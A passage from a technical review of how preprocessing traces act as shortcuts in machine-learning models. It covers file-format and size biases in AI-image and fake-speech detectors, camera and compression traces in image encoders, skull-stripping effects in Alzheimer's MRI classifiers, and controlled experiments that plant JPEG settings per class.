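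The gain can't be attributed to file format alone, because the team also matched image sizes, balanced the subjects and changed the cropping. One result suggests that size mattered. With these changes, detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion became about seven percentage points worse at recognising images from Wukong, a generator with the same output size. The shared size had probably raised the earlier score.

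### Detectors in 2026

In *BIAS-ID* (2026), Ricker, Fischer and Quiring propose a measure of such bias in finished detectors. They apply a change such as compression to each image and record the shift in the detector's score, which runs from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). They average the shifts separately for real and generated images, then add the two averages. If compression only makes the detector less certain, scores for real images should rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated ones should fall by a similar amount, so the sum stays near zero. If both move the same way, the detector is biased towards one answer. The overall measure is the average absolute value of this sum across compression levels, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

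The researchers applied it to six released detectors, using 1,000 resized raw photographs and generated images made to match them. For JPEG compression, the results ranged from 0.075 for B-Free, whose developers designed its training to avoid such biases, to 1.074 for AIDE. The other four scored between 0.15 and 0.28.

The assumption of equal movement would fail for a detector that responds only to traces left by generators. Once compression had erased those traces, generated images would score as real while the scores of real images would not change, and the measure would count this loss of evidence as bias. This doesn't explain AIDE's result, because compression lowered its scores for real photographs by 0.55 on average, slightly more than for generated ones.

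Scores can't fall below zero, so AIDE must have given the uncompressed photographs an average of at least 0.55, which means it leaned towards calling them generated. The real images in its training data came from ImageNet, which consists of JPEGs, so a format bias in that data could explain the scores. Ricker and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, suggesting that AIDE is sensitive to compression because it uses fine image detail.

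AIDE's average accuracy on the same images rose with compression, because it classified more of the real photographs as real, so the fault would not have been visible from accuracy alone. Each of the six detectors was biased under at least one of the changes the team tried, which also included resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. Three, for instance, tended to rate enlarged images as more likely to be generated.

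Some detectors of AI-generated images are not trained on labelled examples. They use an existing model to calculate a score, such as how accurately an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) reproduces the image. Generated images tend to be easier to rebuild. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested such methods on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage.

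Saving every image as a JPEG of quality 95 to equalise the formats changed the overall AUCs by at most 0.010. This makes sense because these methods had never seen the benchmark's labels, so they couldn't have learned that real photographs are JPEGs. The format difference did, however, distort a claim about robustness. One version of the autoencoder method had appeared to improve under heavy compression, from an AUC of 0.740 to 0.762. After equalisation, the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from BigGAN images.

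Re-saving every image as a JPEG does not fully solve the problem, as Grommelt and colleagues had pointed out about a similar practice. The photographs have then been compressed twice and the generated images once, and double compression leaves its own traces.

Image size had a much larger effect on these methods. With one version of the autoencoder method, the AUC for BigGAN images was 0.911 when the pipeline resized each image's short side to 512 pixels, and 0.528 when the images stayed at their original size. For Midjourney's large images, resizing lowered the AUC from 0.989 to 0.834. Enlarging a 128-pixel image to 512 pixels makes it very smooth, and smooth images are probably easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. If so, much of the 0.911 reflects the small size of BigGAN's images rather than signs that they were generated. Zhou and Wang had only 100 images per generator, but a difference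 of 0.38 is too large to be sampling noise.

Matching file formats does not remove every processing trace either. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu studied photographs in which an AI tool had replaced one region. Many such tools pass the whole image through an autoencoder, which slightly alters even the parts outside that region. The researchers saved all their images with the same JPEG procedure, so file format could not reveal the label.

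One detector labelled 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only been passed through an autoencoder and contained no generated content. It was responding to a trace that this processing left across the whole picture. Other detectors also did much worse on edited pictures that lacked the trace. The trace is useful evidence that AI software has processed a file, but it is a shortcut if the detector is meant to identify AI-generated content in the picture.

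### What a resizing residual contains

Saleknia and Sabokrou's *What Are We Really Measuring?* (April 2026) tested how well networks could identify which of three large web collections, YFCC, CC or DataComp, a photograph came from. Networks were right 84 to 87% of the time from the photograph itself and 88 to 89% of the time from its residual, the distortion left by resizing. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

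The comparison does not establish that resizing artifacts matter more than content, because a residual doesn't isolate the artifact. When a pipeline shrinks a photograph from 1,000 pixels to 224, it can keep only the coarsest 22% of the range of detail along each side. The residual is largely the lost detail with its sign reversed, including hair, leaves, small print and camera noise. The networks' inputs were also 224 pixels wide, so how much of that detail reached them depended on how the pipeline shrank the residuals.

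Fine detail depends on what a photograph shows. The researchers describe YFCC as rich in landscapes and streets, CC in people and interiors, and DataComp in product pictures and graphics. A network could learn from the residuals to tell foliage from a plain studio background without using any trace of resizing.

The residuals also encode image size directly. An image smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when it is resized to 224 pixels and back, so its residual is nearly blank. Most of the images around 100 pixels in size came from DataComp. The higher accuracy on residuals may therefore come from a size cue that the experiment made easier to detect.

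Three other experiments in the same study separate size from content, with varying success. In the most informative one, the researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels and 1,000 at 640 by 640, then gave them to three networks trained on ordinary photographs. The pipeline resized all the textures to the same input size. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of the small textures to DataComp, the collection with the most images of that size, and 49 to 57% of the large ones to CC, which has the most images around 640 pixels.

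Since the textures showed nothing recognisable, the networks must have responded to traces of the original size. This shows that the networks can use the cue, which a correlation alone would not show. It doesn't show how much they rely on it for real photographs, where they can also use the content.

In another experiment, the researchers enlarged DataComp images with a network that adds plausible detail, then trained a model to tell the enlarged versions from the originals. The model was right 95% of the time. Content can't explain this result because both versions showed the same things, but the enlarging network may have left its own traces besides those of the change in size.

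In the weakest of the three experiments, the researchers shrank every photograph to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224. Accuracy at identifying which collection a photograph came from fell to between 68 and 72%. The researchers had hoped to reduce the differences in resizing history, but this step also discards three-quarters of the pixels, so some of the drop in accuracy must have come from the loss of image content.

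### Silence at the ends of speech recordings

The same kind of audit works on sound. ASVspoof 2019, a widely used dataset for training detectors of fake speech, contains genuine recordings and clips that computers synthesised or converted from another voice. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues report in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the genuine clips had longer silences at the beginning and end. They attribute the difference to preprocessing, since developers usually trim silence from the recordings they use to train speech synthesisers, and the synthesisers then produce speech with little silence around it.

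Their control classifier was a small neural network that received one number per clip, the length of the opening silence. Researchers in this field measure performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine clips as often as it accepts fake ones. Random guessing gives 50%. The control's equal error rate was 15.1% on the test set and 31.1% on the validation set, which contained different kinds of fake, so the strength of the cue depends on how the fakes were made.

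Müller and colleagues also checked whether full detectors use the silence. A network trained on the original clips had an error rate of 7.4%, which rose to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from only the test clips. Part of this increase may have occurred because the network had not been trained on trimmed clips. But when they trimmed the training clips too, three networks still had error rates of 26 to 27%, compared with 6 to 8% for the same designs with the silence left in.

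Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* that the content of the silence matters as well as its length, because synthesisers fill it with sound that differs from the faint background noise of a real recording. A detector that uses this difference is arguably working as intended. Trimming the silence removes this legitimate evidence along with the duration shortcut, so the higher error rates after trimming overstate how much the detectors relied on duration.

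Elabid and Arar (2026) report in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* that the 2021 ASVspoof challenge included hidden test sets without the non-speech parts, and that the leading systems did worse on them. In one of the best-known comparisons by Müller and colleagues, the error of a detector called RawNet2 rose from 3.6% to 15.5% after training on trimmed clips. Elabid and Arar note that Müller and colleagues don't say whether they trimmed the test clips too.

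Researchers still use the 2019 dataset with its silences left in. Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on features from each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a released speech model. When they trimmed the silences from only the test clips, the error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. They recommend reporting results with and without trimming. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) describes a similar cue in FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of manipulated videos, where an opening silence appears in every type of manipulation that includes fake audio.

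Padding can also cause problems in audio, where many pipelines add zeros to short clips to make them all the same length. WavLM's first layer normalises its values over the whole clip, including the zeros, so padding changes the features of the speech itself. In a sample of 500 clips, padding changed the speech features at one layer by 31% on average, and by 44% after trimming. Masking the padding reduced the effect but did not remove it, so Elabid and Arar fed each clip to WavLM at its own length. They did not test whether padding reveals the label, but it could wherever genuine and fake clips differ in length.

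## Measurements on released image encoders

An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, for other models to use. WavLM, the speech model whose features change with padding, is one example, and image encoders work the same way. A developer who wants to sort photographs of birds can download an image encoder, freeze its weights and train a small classifier on its features. This saves a lot of computing, but the classifier depends on whatever the encoder learned during pretraining, the training done before release. The developer often can't audit the pretraining data because many companies keep it private.

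Ramos and colleagues measured how strongly 47 released encoders respond to image processing and camera settings. The encoders belong to three families:

| Family | Number | Task during pretraining | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | 24 | Match images with their captions | CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP |
| Supervised | 11 | Name the ImageNet class | ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT |
| Self-supervised | 12 | Learn from images without labels or captions | DINO, DINOv2, MoCo v3 |

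### Predicting the processing from the features

The researchers took photographs from ImageNet and processed each training photograph with a randomly chosen setting. They then ran the photographs through a frozen encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the encoder's features. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer. They tested the classifier on new photographs.

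| Operation | Possible settings | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, with full or reduced colour detail | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, moderate or strong | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Half, original or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box | 25% |

Because the settings were random, a photograph's content could not help predict its setting. Accuracy above chance therefore means the processing left a trace in the features. The trace must also have survived the encoder's own input pipeline, which typically resizes every image again and crops it.

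Some vision-language encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, which makes sense because the four rules differ only in how they blend neighbouring pixels, and the researchers changed each side of the image by at most 20%. The best vision-language and supervised encoders still scored well above the 25% expected by chance, both on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

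Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The best encoder on all four operations was a vision-language model built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and the supervised ConvNeXts also did well.

A person could probably see the effect of the strongest sharpening. To sharpen an image, the researchers multiplied it by a factor α and added (1 − α) times a blurred copy. A pixel with a value of 120 and a blurred value of 110 becomes 130 at α = 2 and 150 at α = 4, the strongest setting. The compression settings are a better test of invisible traces, since few people would notice the difference between JPEG qualities 85 and 95.

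The families differ in other ways besides their pretraining task. For example, all four supervised ConvNeXts take images 384 pixels wide, while the other supervised encoders take images 224 pixels wide. Compression and interpolation leave much of their trace in fine detail, and a larger input keeps more of that detail, so input size may explain part of ConvNeXt's result.

### Camera settings and the masked photograph

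A camera's traces are already in the stored file before any preprocessing, but like preprocessing artifacts in the strict sense, they can reach the network without anyone seeing them. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with the camera information in their files, and trained linear classifiers to predict properties such as the manufacturer, the exposure time and whether the camera was a phone.

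Here the researchers could not assign the settings at random. Ramos and colleagues give the example of ISO, the setting for a sensor's sensitivity to light. If photographers use high ISO values at night, a classifier could predict the ISO just by recognising night scenes. The team limited each photographer to ten pictures a month and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. They also masked the middle 90% of every picture, leaving only a thin frame visible. The mask reduced the encoders' accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects to almost chance.

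With the mask in place, the classifier could still tell phones from other cameras more than 70% of the time for most vision-language encoders (chance is 50%). SigLIP, the self-supervised encoders and the supervised encoders other than ConvNeXt retained less camera information.

The masked results for ISO and exposure could still partly reflect image content, because the thin visible frame may be enough to tell night from day, even if it is too little to recognise a dog. Accuracy was higher without the mask, and Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is due to correlations between content and camera settings. That is plausible, but an unmasked picture also has ten times as many visible pixels that could carry a trace of the camera.

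The self-supervised encoders retain some camera information despite their low scores. On ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures that other researchers rephotographed under many settings, encoders from all three families scored well above chance. Its settings cover a much wider range, with ISO values from 200 to 12,800 instead of 50 to 3,200, so the differences are probably easier to detect.

### When processing agrees or conflicts with content

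Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to test whether the traces affect recognition. It compares a test image's features with those of every training image and predicts the label by a vote among the most similar ones. They used the ten nearest images for ImageNet and only the nearest one for iNaturalist.

The researchers then varied which images were processed the same way as the test image. Suppose the test image shows a dog and is saved at JPEG quality 75, and the training set has two images, one of another dog and one of a wolf. When all three images are saved at quality 75, the test image has a similarity of 0.80 to the other dog and 0.74 to the wolf. Suppose also that a mismatch in JPEG quality lowers any similarity by 0.10.

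| Training images | Similarity to dog | Similarity to wolf | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at quality 75 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Dog |
| Both at quality 95 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Dog |
| Dog at 75, wolf at 95 (agreement) | 0.80 | 0.64 | Dog |
| Dog at 95, wolf at 75 (conflict) | 0.70 | 0.74 | Wolf |

In the conflict condition, the matching JPEG setting raises the wolf's similarity above the dog's. An ordinary robustness test can miss this effect because it compresses the test images differently from all the training images, which lowers both similarities equally and leaves their order unchanged (second row). In the actual experiments, too, accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline when all the training images differed from the test image in the same way.

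The distraction score, which *Invisible Shortcuts* defines formally, is the gap between accuracy under agreement and accuracy under conflict:

Δ = |A_agree − A_conflict|

In a hypothetical test with ten images, each image's lead is its similarity to the nearest correct image minus its similarity to the nearest wrong one. With identical processing, the leads are −0.12, −0.05, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, so a classifier that uses only the nearest image gets eight right. If agreement adds 0.10 to every lead, the classifier gets nine right, and if conflict subtracts 0.10, it gets five right. The distraction score is the difference between these two accuracies, 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points.

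The answer changed only for the four images with leads between −0.10 and 0.10. The score therefore depends on both how strong the trace is and how close the classes are. An encoder could retain a clear trace of compression and still score zero on a dataset whose classes are far apart, such as cats and lorries.

Ramos and colleagues show the ten nearest neighbours of one photograph in each condition, using a vision-language ConvNeXt. Four of the ten had the correct label when all the images shared a JPEG setting, compared with eight under agreement and two under conflict. This example comes from one of the most affected encoders, so it is weak evidence of the average effect.

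Across the encoders, compression had the largest effect on accuracy, followed by sharpening and resizing. Changing the interpolation rule mostly made no significant difference. The vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, and the self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive.

*Invisible Shortcuts* reports distraction scores of 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing in a ResNet-50 that the same group trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network's normal accuracy was 78.2%. Resizing affected this network more than compression did, so the overall ranking doesn't hold for every encoder.

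### The same scene through two cameras

Ramos and colleagues also took 730 pairs of photographs for a dataset called PairCams. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Both cameras used automatic exposure and white balance, without flash. The two pictures have almost identical content, so an encoder that captures content well should place them close together.

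The task was to find a query photograph's partner, taken with the other type of camera, in a collection of pictures. In one version, the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the partner. In the other, they came from the same type as the query, which made the encoder more likely to pick them if it responded to camera type.

Every encoder did worse in the second version, where the wrong pictures shared the query's camera type. One that had almost always ranked the partner first did so only about 85% of the time. The vision-language encoders again showed the largest gaps between versions. The gap for the ResNet-50 in *Invisible Shortcuts* was 3.5 percentage points.

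This experiment uses real differences between cameras instead of changes made afterwards in software. But it can't separate the effects of the lens and sensor from those of the camera's internal processing, which is heavy in modern phones.

### A trace in the features may go unused

As with position, a network's features can contain a trace that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe (a classifier trained to predict a property from the features) may pick up information left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) makes the same point about language models.

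The best encoders in the encoder study retained enough information to identify the interpolation rule well above chance, yet changing the rule hardly affected recognition. The ResNet-50 shows a milder version of this pattern. A linear classifier could identify the JPEG setting from its features 37.3% of the time, more than twice the chance rate, but the ResNet-50's recognition accuracy differed by only 2.7 points between agreement and conflict.

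The nearest-neighbour test is more informative than a probe because it measures an effect on the classifier's prediction. But a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot learn which features to ignore. A classifier trained on the same features could give little weight to those that carry compression traces, or a lot if compression predicted the label in its training data. A developer would have to repeat the test on the finished classifier to find out how much compression affects its predictions.

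The conflict condition is also artificial. The researchers had to process the training set differently for each test image, so that all the incorrect matches, and none of the correct ones, shared its processing setting. They describe this as an extreme case that could still arise in practice for a particular image. When they assigned settings to the training images at random, which is closer to an ordinary mixed collection, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline.

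Pathologists' images of tissue vary between hospitals, so researchers can measure such conflicts without creating them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) takes the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in an encoder's feature space and divides the number that share the image's tissue or cancer type by the number that share its hospital.

Neighbours that share both the tissue type and the hospital count on both sides of this ratio and can hide the hospital's influence. Suppose 40 of an image's 50 neighbours share both, two share only the tissue type, four share only the hospital, and four share neither. The ratio is 42/44, or 0.95, which looks nearly balanced. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a newer version that counts only the neighbours sharing one of the two. This gives 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33,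 which shows that the hospital has more influence than the tissue type among these neighbours. Hospitals may differ in how they stain and scan tissue as well as in how they process files, so neither measure isolates preprocessing.

### The augmentation hypothesis

Ramos and colleagues suspected that the vision-language encoders were more sensitive because their pretraining used weak augmentation. Augmentation alters training images at random, for example by changing their colours or blurring them. Self-supervised methods typically augment heavily and train the network to produce similar features for different versions of the same picture. This favours features that don't depend on whatever the alterations change, including much of the fine detail that carries compression and resizing traces.

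To test this, the researchers trained a vision-language model on about 15 million images, with and without random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. They ran the comparison both from scratch and starting from a released model. The augmentations made the processing much harder to predict and greatly reduced its effect on recognition. They also made camera information harder to predict, but less consistently.

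This supports the hypothesis for one architecture, but it doesn't establish that weak augmentation caused the differences among the 47 released encoders. SigLIP doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because its developers didn't use heavy augmentation either, yet it retains less information about compression than other vision-language models. Ramos and colleagues said they could not definitively identify the source, because retraining such models is expensive and many of the datasets are private. They later tested whether correlations between processing and content in the pretraining data could be another cause.

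## Experiments that change one preprocessing step and retrain the model

Researchers can isolate the effect of a preprocessing step by training the same network several times and changing only that step between runs. If the trained networks differ by more than repeated runs with identical preprocessing normally do, the step caused the difference. Comparing released encoders can't show why some respond more strongly to compression than others, because they differ in design, pretraining data and input size.

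Retraining also prevents a model's score from changing merely because the edited inputs are unlike its training data. When Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the padding on aeroplane photographs with noise, the score may have fallen partly because no training image had such a border. Training the network on noise-padded photographs from the start would rule out this explanation.

Retraining experiments have limits. Training starts from random weights, so a difference between single runs may be due to chance. One preprocessing step can also change several things in an image at once, as removing the skull from a brain scan does, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the model. Retraining also shows how a step tends to affect a type of network, but a particular released model may respond differently.

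### Eight versions of the same brain scans

Skull-stripping is a routine step in brain imaging that removes the scalp, skull and neck from a scan. Software estimates which parts of the scan are brain and sets everything else to zero. This creates a sharp edge, absent from the original scan, between the brain and a black background.

Christian Tinauer and others at the Medical University of Graz tested how skull-stripping affects networks that detect Alzheimer's disease. They released the study as a preprint, *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (2025), and published it in December 2025 as *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) database, with 990 from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Each person's scans were all in the same set (training,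 validation or test), so that a network could not score well by recognising individuals.

The pipeline warped every scan to fit a standard brain and rescaled its brightness. The team then made eight versions of each scan, four with the skull and four without it. In each group of four, one version had the full range of brightness and the other three were black and white. To make these three, the team turned every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) above a threshold white and the rest black. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter, the brain's inner tissue.

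Converting each voxel of a scan to either black or white removes the contrast between grey and white matter, which can change in Alzheimer's disease, but preserves shapes. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan is close to a silhouette of the brain.

The team trained a small network 30 times on each version, using ten random data splits and three sets of starting weights, and left out runs that failed to converge. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

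| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Full brightness range | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white then lowered it by at most 3.5 points, so a network can reach about 80% accuracy without any contrast between grey and white matter. A network might still use that contrast when it is available, because shape and contrast could provide the same information.

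In the team's layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps, relevance was concentrated along the brain's outline for the networks trained on skull-stripped scans. The maps from the black-and-white versions had an average correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from the full-brightness version, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for the versions with the skull. The team concludes that volume and shape matter more than contrast.

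However, the resemblance is only moderate. When the researchers compared only the areas holding the top 10% of relevance, the overlap was 15 to 17% of the combined area. They did not report how similar the maps are for two full-brightness networks with different starting weights, so it's hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the missing contrast and how much from chance.

### What the significance tests can detect

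The researchers used McNemar's test to compare networks on the same test scans. The test uses only the scans that only one of the two networks classified correctly. If the first network alone was correct on 40 scans and the second alone on 15, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers compared the stripped, full-brightness network with the seven alternatives, run by run, on accuracy, sensitivity (the share of patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy people classified as healthy). After correction for the number of tests, 120 of the 600 comparisons remained significant (122 according to a table caption in the preprint's supplement), although the text reports "little to no evidence" of significant differences.

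That phrase refers to only four of the alternatives: the three black-and-white versions without the skull and the 41.25% version with the skull. It is reasonable for those four, which account for 20 of the 120 significant results. The other three versions with the skull account for the remaining 100. But the abstract's statement that performance remained stable across preprocessing conditions doesn't fit the average accuracies, which ranged from 62.5% to 81.6%.

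Even for those four versions, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equal performance. Each test set had about 300 scans, and the correction for 600 tests is strict. The smallest accuracy difference that reached significance in a single run was about ten percentage points, so these tests would usually miss a real difference of three or four points.

Conversely, some of the 120 results look more certain than they are, because McNemar's test treats scans as independent. The 300 test scans come from only about 54 people, and a network that misclassifies one scan of a person will probably misclassify the others too.

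### Is the brain's outline a shortcut?

The published article describes the networks' reliance on the outline as shortcut learning. That term fits only if developers didn't intend the model to use the outline, which is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, as a sign of the disease. The article describes the cues as "artificially introduced yet well-established features like volumetry". The preprint announced a previously undiscovered Clever Hans effect, while the journal abstract refers more cautiously to "potentially unintended cues".

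The outline can reflect both real shrinkage and errors in the mask, the boundary that the software draws around the brain. Warping to a standard brain only partly removes the shrinkage because some regions lose more tissue than others. If the software tends to cut too deep in patients, or to leave extra tissue, a network can use these errors as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A network that measures shrinkage instead is doing roughly what a radiologist would do, although it may miss subtler signs of the disease.

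Some evidence suggests that mask errors depend on diagnosis. *Quantitative Evaluation of Automated Skull-Stripping Methods Applied to Contemporary and Legacy Images* (Fennema-Notestine, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2006) compared the output of four skull-stripping programs with masks that two anatomists drew by hand on six slices of each scan. Scans from Alzheimer's patients were the hardest to strip, possibly because the disease reduces image contrast and obscures edges. BET and 3dIntracranial were less consistent across diagnoses than the other two programs.

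That study included only eight Alzheimer's patients and tested software from two decades ago. The Graz team made its masks with SIENAX, which is part of the same software package as BET, but did not compare them with hand-drawn masks. It is therefore unknown whether the errors in the masks differed between patients and healthy people.

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) studied skull-stripping in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, using 264 scans from 128 patients and 378 scans from 290 healthy people. Their networks relied mostly on the scalp and skull when these were present, and on the brain's edge when they were not. The best standard network had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82.1%.

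The researchers also trained a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a weighted sum, on the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities that enlarge as the brain shrinks). The regression's balanced accuracy was 82.0%. They calculated these volumes without the masks that had produced the networks' inputs, so errors in those masks can't explain the result. Volume alone is enough to account for the networks' accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the networks used it. Tinauer and colleagues say they can't entirely rule out a contribution from biased masks.

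One result from the 2025 experiment is consistent with this. Black-and-white scans with the skull still present gave 78.0% accuracy at the highest threshold, close to the 81.6% for skull-stripped scans. In this type of scan, the fluid around the brain is darker than the brain, so a high threshold probably separates brain from skull without a mask. If so, thresholding would provide most of the gain from skull-stripping without its artificial edge. But in one cluster of that network's maps, parts of the skull were relevant to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, so its accuracy may not come from the brain alone.

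No one seems to have published a direct reply to the 2025 study, but Mashhadi and Marinescu (2025), in *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection*, interpret a similar result differently. Skull-stripping raised the balanced accuracy of their MRI classifier, also trained on ADNI scans, from 78.2% to 82.0%, which they attribute to the removal of irrelevant information in the skull. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because stripping removes the skull and adds an edge in the same step. The gain is also not much larger than the reported standard error for the stripped version, about three points.

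Separating the explanations would require more retraining. One option is to use hand-drawn masks, which should contain fewer errors related to diagnosis. Another is to enlarge every mask by a few millimetres, so that the artificial edge falls in the surrounding fluid instead of following the brain's surface. If accuracy stayed near 82% with the enlarged masks, the exact position of the cut would matter little.

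### The same networks on Austrian scans

The Graz team also tested the trained networks on scans from Austria, 358 from patients and 401 from healthy people, using the same preprocessing as before. Labelling every scan "healthy" would be correct 53% of the time.

| Version of the scan | With skull: ADNI | With skull: Austria | Without skull: ADNI | Without skull: Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brightness range | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
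| 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 52.5% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% | 81.6% | about 68% |

Skull-stripping produced a gain of ten points on the ADNI test set but less than one point elsewhere, so testing only on ADNI would have overstated its benefit.

*Pfungst and Clever Hans* offers an explanation. Whole-head voxel counts were similar in the ADNI and Austrian scans, but the counts after skull-stripping differed systematically. If a network had learned a threshold between healthy and shrunken brains from the ADNI scans, that threshold would be wrong for the Austrian ones. This could happen even if the network measured real shrinkage, because a consistent difference in how the software strips the skull would distort the measurement.

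The explanation can't be complete, since the black-and-white networks also lost accuracy when the skull was present. At the 27.5% threshold, accuracy fell by 21 points with the skull and 27 without it. A fixed threshold is probably sensitive to differences in scanner contrast whether or not the skull is removed. Still, at every brightness setting, the networks trained on stripped scans lost about 5 to 10 points more than those trained on whole heads. This suggests that what a network learns from skull-stripped scans transfers less well to another source.

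### Training a network to look inside the brain

In the 2022 study, Tinauer and colleagues also tried to train networks that rely on neither the skull nor the edge of the mask. They computed an attribution map for each scan during training and added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − Σ_v M_v R_v

Here R_v is the relevance of voxel v, and M_v is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Relevance inside the brain lowers the loss. Because the total relevance is fixed, more relevance inside the brain means less on the skull. The network receives the whole head, without an artificial edge, and needs the mask only during training.

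On scans aligned to the standard brain by simple shifts and rotations, balanced accuracy rose from 74.3% with standard networks to 86.2% with the guided network. Standard networks reached 79.5% on stripped versions of the same scans. Relevance moved to tissue next to the ventricles, deep inside the brain. The differences are uncertain because the guided network's results varied by about six points between the five parts of the data used for testing. The researchers had no separate test set and chose the standard networks by their accuracy on the same held-out data, which makes those networks' scores too high. Because the new training term rewards maps with relevance in the right place, the improved maps are not independent evidence that the network relies on better features.

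### Giving each class its own JPEG setting

In brain scans, the suspected cue is tied to the disease, and researchers can't reassign diagnoses at random. With photographs, they can create the correlation between cue and label themselves, as Vladan Stojnić, Ryan Ramos and others did in *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026) to find out why image encoders respond to processing traces.

In one experiment, researchers defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour detail. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and recompressed every training photograph. Each photograph received its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise one of the 22 at random. At p = 0 the setting is unrelated to the class, and at p = 100% every photograph in a class has the same setting.

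With 1,000 classes and 22 settings, about 45 classes share each setting, so compression alone can't identify a class. But it can decide between two candidates. Suppose a picture looks equally like a husky and a wolf, and the two classes have different settings. If the picture has the husky setting, the odds in favour of "husky" are

(p + (1 − p)/22) / ((1 − p)/22)

which comes to about 3.4 to 1 at p = 10% and 89 to 1 at p = 80%. A network that can read the setting therefore gains a great deal from it in training, even though the difference is almost invisible to people.

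The team trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of seven versions of the dataset. As p increased, the distraction score rose, and a linear classifier could predict the JPEG setting more accurately from the network's features.

When the test photographs were recompressed by the same rule as the training set, object recognition accuracy rose with p, because the compression setting still helped the network choose between similar classes. On the original test photographs, which lacked the planted link between setting and class, weak correlations did not noticeably change accuracy, but strong ones lowered it. A developer who recompressed both sets by the same rule would therefore see accuracy rise even when a strong correlation had made the network less accurate on the original photographs.

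The researchers also examined how easily the JPEG setting could be read from each of the networks' five successive blocks. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, it became easier to read up to the third block and then harder. In a network trained with a strong planted correlation, where the setting helps predict the class, it kept getting easier to read through to the last block. In a plot of two classes at p = 100%, features grouped by JPEG setting, and the classes were almost completely mixed.

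In a variation, the team made the link between trace and class perfect for some classes and absent for the rest, instead of partial for all of them. This generally affected the networks more. An average correlation over a whole dataset can therefore understate the risk if a few classes have a very reliable trace.

### From compression to resizing and cameras

Although the planted correlation involved only JPEG compression, the features also became better predictors of how much the researchers had resized a photograph, which company made the camera and what aperture the photographer had used. Resizing information, like compression information, persisted into the deepest block.

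This is likely because the traces of compression and enlargement overlap. Both processes affect fine detail, so filters that detect one can help detect the other. When training rewards the network for preserving fine detail, the network also preserves other information in that detail.

The team repeated the experiment with resizing as the planted cue, using 13 scale factors from a quarter to four times the original area. Sensitivity again rose with the strength of the correlation. Two transformer networks trained with planted JPEG settings behaved like the ResNet-50. These results are strong evidence that a correlation between processing and class can cause sensitivity to processing traces, because the researchers assigned the settings at random and varied only how strongly the settings correlated with the class.

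### How strong is the correlation in ordinary photographs?

The researchers measured the natural link between JPEG setting and class using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible one. It starts from a table that counts the images of each class at each setting, and compares the counts with those expected if class and setting were unrelated:

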